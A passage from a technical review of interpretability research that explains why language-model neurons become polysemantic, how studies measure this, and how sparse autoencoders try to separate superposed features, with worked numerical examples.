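Both neurons depend equally on both features, so both are polysemantic. But the feature directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), have a dot product of zero, so each feature has a capacity of 1. A linear decoder can recover both features exactly, even when they are active together, and the features are not in superposition.

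*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity in general to this freedom to choose axes. Its example is a three-dimensional space with one axis each for "noun", "singular" and "animal". A different set of axes describes the same points but mixes the three concepts in its coordinates. The paper applies this explanation to an image classifier in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

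The argument works well for the residual stream but is incomplete for neurons, whose nonlinearity makes their axes special. ReLU would turn the −0.71 in the table into 0. A quotation at strength 2 would then give the activations (0, 1.41), the same as both features together at strength 1, so the rotated arrangement would lose information.

More generally, ReLU activations are never negative, so the dot product of the activations that two features produce when each occurs alone can be zero only if no neuron is active for both. Perpendicular features can therefore share a ReLU neuron only if it is already active when both are absent, so that one of them can lower its activation. A bias of 1 on neuron 1 would make this possible in the example, but the ReLU would then have no effect on that neuron for any input in the table. Smooth activation functions that allow slightly negative values relax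 the restriction only a little.

This favours aligning features with neurons during training, but the effect may be weak. In the example, the ReLU causes confusion only when both features are active. If that is very rare, the confusion adds little to the average loss, and regularisation or the randomness of training may matter more than the benefit of alignment.

Some computations also need mixed neurons. One way to multiply two numbers is

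xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. A layer can approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons, which then respond to the sum or the difference of x and y. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to two unrelated quantities, even though the layer represents only two quantities and has plenty of neurons. Arguably, the sum and the difference are the real features here.

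If rotation is the cause, a single rotation of the layer's activations should give every feature its own axis and remove all interference. If the cause is a shortage of neurons, no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes.

### Accidents of training

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) showed that features can share a unit by chance even when there are enough units for all of them, a phenomenon called incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in detail.

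The network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden units (m) as features (n) and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss for a feature with direction wᵢ is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁

The three terms push each direction towards length 1, discourage positive dot products between directions, and penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Here λ is only the strength of the penalty.

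Each feature begins with small random weights to all the units. The push towards length 1 increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

Two given features have their largest weights on the same unit with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both lose the unit. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the output ReLU removes the error. Sharing then costs nothing, and both features stay. Opposite signs occur half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic units is approximately

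n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic units in a network of 256 units and four in a network of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range of widths and found the formula fairly accurate. The expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,384 units, or 64 per feature.

Rotation can't explain this result, because Lecomte reported that all the trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1, so each feature lay along the axis of a single unit. A shortage of units can't explain it either, because there was an unused unit for every feature that shared a unit.

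Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the hidden units, like the penalty, can produce incidental polysemanticity. Both give the hidden units a privileged basis, which this network would otherwise lack.

The experiment differs from a language model because its hidden units have no nonlinearity, so one feature can make a unit positive and another can make it negative. A ReLU neuron couldn't separate two features by sign. The report suggests that other arrangements might be equally harmless, for instance if two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is present.

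The training data also make sharing unusually easy, because no two features ever appear together. In the discussion of *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that most of the effect would disappear if features were active independently and reasonably often. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely in practice, but agreed that the question needed testing. The size of the effect in language models therefore depends on how often features co-occur, which the experiment did not vary.

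Varying the number of neurons, m, can help show whether features share neurons by accident or because there are too few neurons. Sharing caused by a shortage should end once there are enough neurons for all the features, whereas accidental sharing should decline gradually, in proportion to 1/m. Training from different random weights is a poor test on its own. Accidental sharing should pair different features each time, but networks with too few neurons may also combine features arbitrarily.

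### Features that are not single directions

All three explanations assume that each feature has one direction, which is a poor description of a quantity such as an angle. If a network represents an angle θ with the four numbers cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, a neuron that reads cos 2θ is most active at 0 and 180 degrees. To a researcher who treats each angle as a separate feature, this neuron appears to respond to two features, but its activation is a simple function of one variable.

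The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves, and some of them give the same response when a curve turns by 180 degrees. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found a subspace that represents orientation continuously, including components that repeat two or more times per full turn. They conclude that these neurons respond to the component that repeats twice per turn.

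Fel and colleagues' method resembles a sparse autoencoder but looks for groups of directions that become active together. In DINOv3, a newer vision model, each group could use up to 16 dimensions, and most concepts effectively used two to four. They don't consider this a final answer, and a method that assumes groups of directions may favour multi-dimensional concepts. The estimate also applies only to vision models.

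*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) provides similar evidence for language models. It studied how Llama 2-7b represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The method first searches for functions of the date that a linear map can predict from the activations, then finds the directions the model uses for these functions. Together, the functions and directions trace a curve through several dimensions. This curve is an example of a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or surface. Moving the activations along the curve changed the years the model gave when completing sentences about release dates, so the model uses this representation.

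A neuron reads the residual stream along only one direction. If the curve bends back on itself, a neuron could respond to two separate periods but not to the time between them. The neuron would then appear polysemantic to a researcher who counted each decade as a feature.

Manifolds don't rule out superposition. Modell's definition adds together one point from each concept's manifold:

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η

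Here z₁ might be a date and z₂ a location. Each φ maps a value to a point on a curve or surface, and η stands for everything else. The usual picture is the special case in which the outputs of each φ lie on a straight line. If the curves and surfaces together need more dimensions than the layer has, they must overlap, which is a more general form of the shortage of neurons.

Some features also overlap because they are related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model on real text instead of independent features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a short stretch of Wikipedia. Months formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" near the months they tend to appear with. When "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the reading for "Christmas". The two words tend to occur together,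 so the higher reading is often correct, and the interference can improve the reconstruction.

The layer's width and the training method both affect how much a network uses such overlaps. In an experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction.

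Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared weights, also favours useful overlaps. If each of d features has its own direction of about length 1, the total squared weight is about d. If the features are so correlated that m dimensions capture nearly all their variation, an arrangement based on those correlations needs only about m. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. In the text experiment, clusters of related words became weaker as the network grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

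Ivanov and colleagues argue that such overlaps are worth keeping. The days of the week may share dimensions because the model represents their order, and separating them would discard that information. But if "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, a researcher would want to separate them.

Compositional codes can also make neurons seem to mix features. Three neurons that are each on or off have eight combinations, enough to give each of eight languages its own. Each neuron is then on for four languages that may have nothing in common, and only the combination identifies the language. One can describe this as eight overlapping features or as one variable with eight values. The code can't represent two languages at once, so mixed-language text would be one way to test for it.

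### What training can change and what needs more neurons

The causes respond differently to wider layers and to changes in training:

| Cause | Effect of adding neurons | Possible change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Removes the need to share once every feature can have a neuron | Represent fewer features, usually at the cost of a higher loss |
| Rotation | None by itself | Favour activations that line up with the neurons |
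| Accidental sharing | Declines in proportion to 1/m | Change the starting weights, the penalties or the course of training |
| Manifolds and compositional codes | May give overlapping concepts separate subspaces | Favour simpler codes; some apparent mixing needs only a better description |

Widening a layer is an especially inefficient way to remove polysemanticity that arises by chance. A layer of 10,000 neurons could give each of 10,000 features its own neuron, but the formula for chance collisions would still predict 2,500 polysemantic neurons. With 40,000 neurons, it would predict 625. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a repair that adds fewer neurons. One would duplicate a neuron that represents two features, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

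Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed how much training can affect polysemanticity when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. They compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active on each input. The features were heavily superposed in the network's input, but the network had twice as many neurons as features.

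Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. So a layer can have monosemantic neurons even if its input vector is in superposition.

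The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which keep weak interference from activating them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1, so that no neuron was active, and let weight decay on the biases slowly activate the neurons. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a slightly lower loss than before.

Most of the polysemantic neurons in this experiment responded to most of the features, unlike the chance pairs of Lecomte and colleagues. Even the cleanest networks kept about 64 polysemantic neurons, one for each input dimension. These neurons mainly adjusted the confidence of the network's output, so removing them would probably have made the network worse. The method was also less reliable on the harder task of recovering the absolute values of features that could be negative, where a negative starting bias worked only with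 a high learning rate or little weight decay.

These results depend on having more neurons than features, and fewer active features per input than input dimensions. When about 64 features were active at once, as many as there were input dimensions, the neurons became more polysemantic again. A better starting bias can't increase the layer's capacity. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to get monosemantic neurons by allowing only a few to be active at once, and failed. Their result is consistent with this limit, but doesn't prove that a lack of capacity was the cause.

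Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons made their networks more monosemantic. Having modestly more neurons than features was enough to give every feature at least one monosemantic neuron. But every extra neuron adds computation. When the researchers tried to reduce this computation with a simple form of sparsity during training, the loss rose substantially. Nobody knows how many features a language model's layers represent, so it is also unclear how many extra neurons the model would need.

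## How polysemantic are the neurons of trained language models?

Nobody can yet list the features of a language model, so nobody can calculate how many a typical neuron mixes. Researchers have instead estimated this from the text that activates neurons and from the effects of changing or removing those neurons. Their estimates differ widely, mainly because the studies measure different things.

### Early measurements

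In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made one of the earliest counts of the patterns that activate individual neurons. They studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that most activated each one. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

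The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings contained one of these patterns. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer responds to text ending in "substitutes". From the tenth layer up, more of the patterns were based on meaning, such as text about television programmes.

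The average of 3.6 patterns includes some that overlap, as in a neuron for military text that ends in "base" or "bases", so it isn't a count of unrelated features. It could also be much too low, because the top 25 examples show only what activates a neuron most strongly. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer were active, so an average neuron is active on a large share of all text. The study gives little information about these weaker activations.

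In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues started with individual features and searched for the neurons that represent them. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons. They trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, reducing k from 256 to 1. A feature that a single neuron detects well may have its own neuron, while one that needs several neurons is spread across them in some way.

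The best evidence of superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. In early layers, many neurons fired on a compound but not on either of its words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. In the one-billion-parameter model, three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample.

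Summing the neurons' activations works because their unrelated triggers differ. Suppose that each of three neurons has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 1.5 on some phrase of its own. "Social security" then produces a total of 3, while each of the other phrases produces only 1.5, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Two-word phrases suit such a code especially well because only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere with each other.

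Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of this mechanism in the weights. In theory, neurons that detect phrases in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. This combination was far more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. This evidence is weaker, because Jermyn and colleagues found moderately negative biases in monosemantic neurons.

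Probe results are also ambiguous when one neuron detects "athlete" poorly and several together detect it well. The neurons could be polysemantic, or there could be a clean neuron for each sport. Checking whether the neurons fire together can distinguish these two explanations, because few athletes play several sports, so clean sport neurons would rarely fire together. The check doesn't work for a feature like "living female footballer", which a model might represent with three clean neurons for "living", "female" and "football". These would fire together, just as polysemantic neurons in superposition would.

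A neuron can score very well as a detector of one feature and still respond to others. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which penalizes both false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. A probe's score depends on the examples in its test set, and a neuron's other triggers may be too rare to appear there.

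As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Other features spread across more neurons, possibly because larger models split them. For example, a smaller model might have one neuron for capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

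### Neurons and SAE latents on the same tests

Most later work moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on the assumption that their latents are easier to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption by scoring neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE latents. They also scored a version that keeps only the ten largest activations on each token, and a randomly initialised MLP layer. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an openly available Google model, were:

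| Test | Neurons | Ten largest activations only | SAE latents | Random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Detecting a given concept with few units | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Units with no clear pattern, out of 50 | 36 | 32 | 35 | not tested |

In the first test, a language model writes a short description of what activates a unit, then uses the description to predict where the unit is active in new text. Neurons score slightly below SAE latents. The researchers conclude that neurons and latents are about equally interpretable, and note that the scores for separating correlated concepts are unstable.

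The random layer has learned nothing, but it scores almost as well as the trained neurons on the first two tests. These tests therefore don't reliably distinguish neurons that represent meaningful features from those that don't, so a small difference between neurons and latents on them is weak evidence about how polysemantic the neurons are.

The last row comes from a human check, in which one of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most activated each unit, without knowing which method the unit came from. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of 50 neurons. Geva and colleagues had found a pattern for every neuron, but they studied a smaller model and used a looser standard that required only three matching examples out of 25. A unit without a clear pattern may be polysemantic, or it may represent one feature that the annotator didn't recognise.

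Neurons and learned latents got similar scores even though they were mostly different units. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of the neurons with those of the latents in a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to imitate an MLP layer. Only 5.7% of the neurons closely matched a latent, and 41% had no latent that was even moderately similar.

### The shape of a neuron's output

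Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, measured what they call neuronal entanglement by comparing the distribution of a neuron's output values with a normal distribution. They did not look at which text or concepts the neuron responds to. They count every row of every weight matrix in an MLP layer as a neuron, so some of their "neurons" are coordinates of the layer's output rather than hidden units. For hidden units, the output they measured is the weighted sum before the nonlinearity.

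They first rescale a neuron's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Wasserstein distance then lines up the two distributions by rank and averages the gap between them:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the neuron's outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. Most neurons in the three models they studied had output distributions close to normal. One randomly chosen neuron in Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.05. A small group, which they named Wasserstein neurons, had very irregular distributions, and one of these had a distance of 0.52.

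A second measure, mapping difficulty, connects the Wasserstein distance to superposition. If many features share a space, their directions become more similar, and some neurons have to produce very different outputs for similar inputs. Mapping difficulty measures this by dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs, after rescaling both, and averaging over pairs of inputs. It was closely correlated with the Wasserstein distance.

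Wasserstein neurons are important to the model. Sawmya and colleagues took the 3% of neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances in Llama 3 8B and used a standard compression method to set most of their weights to zero. This damaged the model much more than compressing random neurons, or neurons with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the Wasserstein neurons' weights.

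The researchers then sorted the inputs to each layer into 16 clusters and compressed the neurons separately for each cluster, so that each compressed version handled only similar inputs. This restored much of the lost performance. Within clusters, the distance fell for 98% of the Wasserstein neurons, by a median of 42%. The researchers interpret this as disentangling the neurons.

But the distance doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron represents, and in some cases neurons that represent fewer concepts should have larger distances. For example, a neuron that outputs one value for French text and another for everything else, each half the time, is perfectly monosemantic. Its distance from a normal distribution is 0.54, about the same as that of the Wasserstein neuron above. A neuron that adds up small contributions from hundreds of independent features would have a nearly normal output,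 by the central limit theorem, and a distance close to 0. Splitting the French neuron's inputs into clusters would also reduce its distance if the clusters separated French from other text. The compression results are good evidence that irregular neurons are hard to simplify, but they don't show how many features those neurons represent.

### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a standard test of grammar, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE latents. If neurons were badly mixed, one might have expected even a simple behaviour to involve a very large number of them.

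Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of its inputs instead of one, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity and multiplies it by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative.

The researchers tested subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or vice versa. The researchers measured m, the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the correct and incorrect verbs. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it.

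To find the circuit, they estimate how much each neuron contributes to m and keep the k neurons with the highest estimates. They then set all other neurons to their average activations and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(model) − m(∅))

m(∅) is the value when every neuron is at its average. If the full model has m = 4, the circuit has m = 3.6, and m(∅) = 0, then faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. Its ideal value is 0, because the remaining neurons shouldn't be able to do the task.

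Earlier comparisons found that circuits made of neurons had to be much larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices in those comparisons that each put neurons at a disadvantage.

Those comparisons treated each coordinate of the MLP layer's output, after the down-projection W₂, as a neuron. These coordinates are in the same space as the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. A real neuron writes to nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit that needs one neuron could need thousands of coordinates. Using the activations before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

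The other choice was how to estimate contributions. Most studies use integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original. At each step, it calculates the gradient, the rate at which m changes with the activation. The estimated contribution is the average gradient multiplied by the total change in activation. These estimates are noisy in deep models. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

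Arora and colleagues used RelP instead. It calculates a single gradient in a simplified version of the model, which keeps the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed at their values for the current sentence. The simplified model is linear except for the multiplication inside each neuron, which would cause contributions to be counted twice. For example, in 3 × 5 = 15, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 15 for the 3 and 15 for the 5, which add up to 30. RelP therefore halves the gradients at each multiplication, so that the contributions add up to 15. The researchers use the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and test the circuit in the original model.

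With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and around 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because the method counts a neuron separately at each token position. RelP helped SAE latents only slightly, so the gap between neurons and latents disappeared. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar, and quadrupling the size of the smaller model's SAE hardly changed the comparison.

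The researchers also traced how a version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large contributions and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of their 50 questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

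On addition problems, some neurons were specific to the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, the researchers found a neuron whose estimated contribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums. In random pairs with one sum of each kind, the contribution differed in the same direction at least 90% of the time.

A neuron can have such a clear role in one task and still be polysemantic over all text. The agreement test uses only short sentences with a few fixed structures. If a neuron also responds to chemistry, the test never triggers that response, so it can't make the circuit larger. In the compressed-computation network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, for example, the circuit for any one feature is tiny, although every neuron contributes to many features.

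Some neurons in the agreement circuit seem to be polysemantic. One of the neurons that contribute most at the subject is described as activating positively on chemical production and negatively on French verb forms such as "pourrait". Another activates negatively on English plural subjects and positively, though less consistently, on Spanish and Portuguese words for "can". A language model wrote these descriptions, so they may be wrong, and the second neuron might reflect a single feature related to plurals. But the descriptions are not evidence that the neurons in small circuits are monosemantic.

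Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to two distinct concepts and, when changed, affects the behaviour associated with both. Showing this would require evidence of both the neuron's responses and its effects, which researchers have mostly collected separately. Searches through large amounts of text find many inputs that activate a neuron but don't show how the model uses that activation, and circuit experiments test a neuron's effect in only one task.

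Even a small set of neurons can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues kept 1,000 neurons and removed the less important connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Connections that the model does not need

Some of a model's connections may serve no purpose. If many features share a few dimensions, any weights that pass through those dimensions connect unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-product connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and explain them with the toy model that compresses and restores features.

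The toy model only needs to copy each feature to its own output. Its effective weights form the matrix WᵀW, in which each entry connects one input feature to one output feature. These weights are the dot products between the features' directions, so in the pentagon of five features, each feature has a weight of −0.81 to two of the others. The negative weights exist only because the features have to share two dimensions. Someone who read the weights as a description of the task would wrongly conclude that some features strongly suppress others.

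In an informal note they describe as very preliminary, the researchers trained two such models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests that comparing models is one way to tell the two kinds of weights apart. But in a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not remove the interference.

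*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from the same group at Anthropic, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The study replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder latents, which are more interpretable. Writing out every direct weight between tokens, positions, latents and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual" weights.

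A virtual weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the researchers remove it. The misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

For example, the model correctly predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding the scores from three paths. The direct path from the current token gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention layer to "ely" and the MLP layer to "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total. Examining only the strongest connections on each path would not reveal why the model gets the answer right.

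Across the whole model, large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The model's training loss was about 3.3. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, so most of the connections in this description are nearly unnecessary.

But the remaining virtual weights are still too numerous to read. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights had a positive average effect, although many of these effects were tiny. Keeping 99% of the total benefit would require about 14% of the weights, or about 45 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers think better units would help more than a better rule for removing weights, and note that several of their transcoder latents were polysemantic.

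The weight in the "utions" example runs directly from an input token to an output token, so the example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder. This makes it unusually direct evidence that passing many things through a narrow residual stream produces connections that make the model worse. It is weaker evidence about the MLP neurons, because this path bypasses them.

### Are language models in superposition at all?

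Polysemantic neurons are common in every language model that researchers have examined closely, but they don't prove superposition, since rotated features and accidents of training can also produce them. A long list of interpretable SAE latents doesn't prove it either because, as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. Stronger evidence would come from cases where researchers know the features and can count them.

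Tokens are one such case. The tiny transformer has 16 times as many tokens as residual dimensions, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, their directions have to overlap, yet the model still distinguishes between them. This is the easiest form of superposition, because the model never has to read two tokens from the same position's embedding.

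*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that superposition also explains why larger models have lower loss. The paper compares two regimes in a version of the toy model whose features differ in frequency. Under weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on the total frequency of the ones it leaves out. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on the distribution of frequencies in the data.

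Under strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. If their directions are spread evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss. In the toy model, this held for a wide range of frequency distributions, although the loss fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

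Liu and colleagues then tested this prediction on openly available language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on width m falls roughly as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width therefore divides this part by about 1.9, close to the predicted 2. They also examined the output matrix, which has one row per token, and treated the tokens as features. Token frequencies fell within the range where the toy model makes this prediction.

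The match is encouraging but could have other explanations. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the output matrix and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the model's width or the feature statistics.

Width is also hard to isolate because larger models usually have more layers too. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 152 different shapes and estimated that the best depth grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width, a model with ten times as many parameters should, by this estimate, be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide. In comparisons between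 models of different widths, some of the benefit attributed to reduced interference may therefore come from depth.

For MLP neurons, the evidence is less direct. The phrase detectors of Gurnee and colleagues look very much like superposition, because several polysemantic neurons together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. But 21 compound words are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in a layer of that model. Such layers probably detect more phrases than they have neurons, since there are so many common phrases, but showing this would require recovering and counting the phrases they detect. Sparse autoencoders produce more latents than there are neurons, so they could supply such a count if their latents correspond to features that the model uses.

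## How well do sparse autoencoders separate the features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only to reproduce a model's activations from a few active latents, which are the entries of its dictionary. The training includes no check that the latents match features the model uses, and researchers have no list of true features to compare them with.

### From activations to latents and back

The idea comes from an older technique called sparse dictionary learning. Under superposition, an activation vector x is already a sum of a few feature directions, and the task is to find those directions. An SAE does this with an encoder, which computes the activation of every latent, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions:

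c = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dc + a

The code c has one entry per latent, and usually many more entries than x. Each latent has a row of E, which determines when it is active, and a column of D, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. In the original design, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum is an L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and α sets its strength. The columns of D need a fixed length, or the penalty has to include their length. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long.

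A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so L0, the number of active latents per token, is at most k without a sparsity penalty.

Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart, and that an SAE has found these directions. Its encoder and decoder both use them, b is −0.1 for every latent, a is zero and α is 0.2. A token with French at strength 2 and nothing else has the activation vector (0, 2):

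| Latent | Direction | Dot product with (0, 2) | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.9 |
| Quotation | (0.87, −0.5) | −1 | 0 |
| Python code | (−0.87, −0.5) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder returns 1.9 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.9). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, which gives a loss of 0.39. Without the bias, the reconstruction would be perfect but the loss would be 0.40. The L1 penalty therefore makes an SAE's activations too small for the features it finds, a problem that researchers call shrinkage. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and no bias returns the full value of 2.

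Now suppose that the token also contains a quotation at strength 1, so that its vector is (0.87, 1.5). Without biases, the three dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE understates French and misses the quotation, although the code (2, 1, 0) would reproduce the vector exactly. A different encoder row can't solve this for every token. To measure French correctly when either a quotation or Python code is also present, the row must be at right angles to both of their directions, and in a plane only a row of zeros is.

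A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. Attention needs another design because it mixes information across token positions, as nuppal (2026) explains in *Tracing Feature Circuits*.

### The results that made SAEs popular

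Two groups published the founding results in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Its main comparison uses dictionaries with twice as many latents as dimensions.

A language model predicted each latent's activations from a description written by GPT-4, and the latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, latents scored much higher than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Individual scores were also modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the description of the highest-scoring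 one combined the number 5 with personal names.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect the output. In their test sentences, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They moved the model's predictions towards a different name by patching in latent activations from a sentence with that recipient. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

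Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 latents on their layer of 512 neurons. A human rater gave latents and neurons scores out of 14. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about that neuron.

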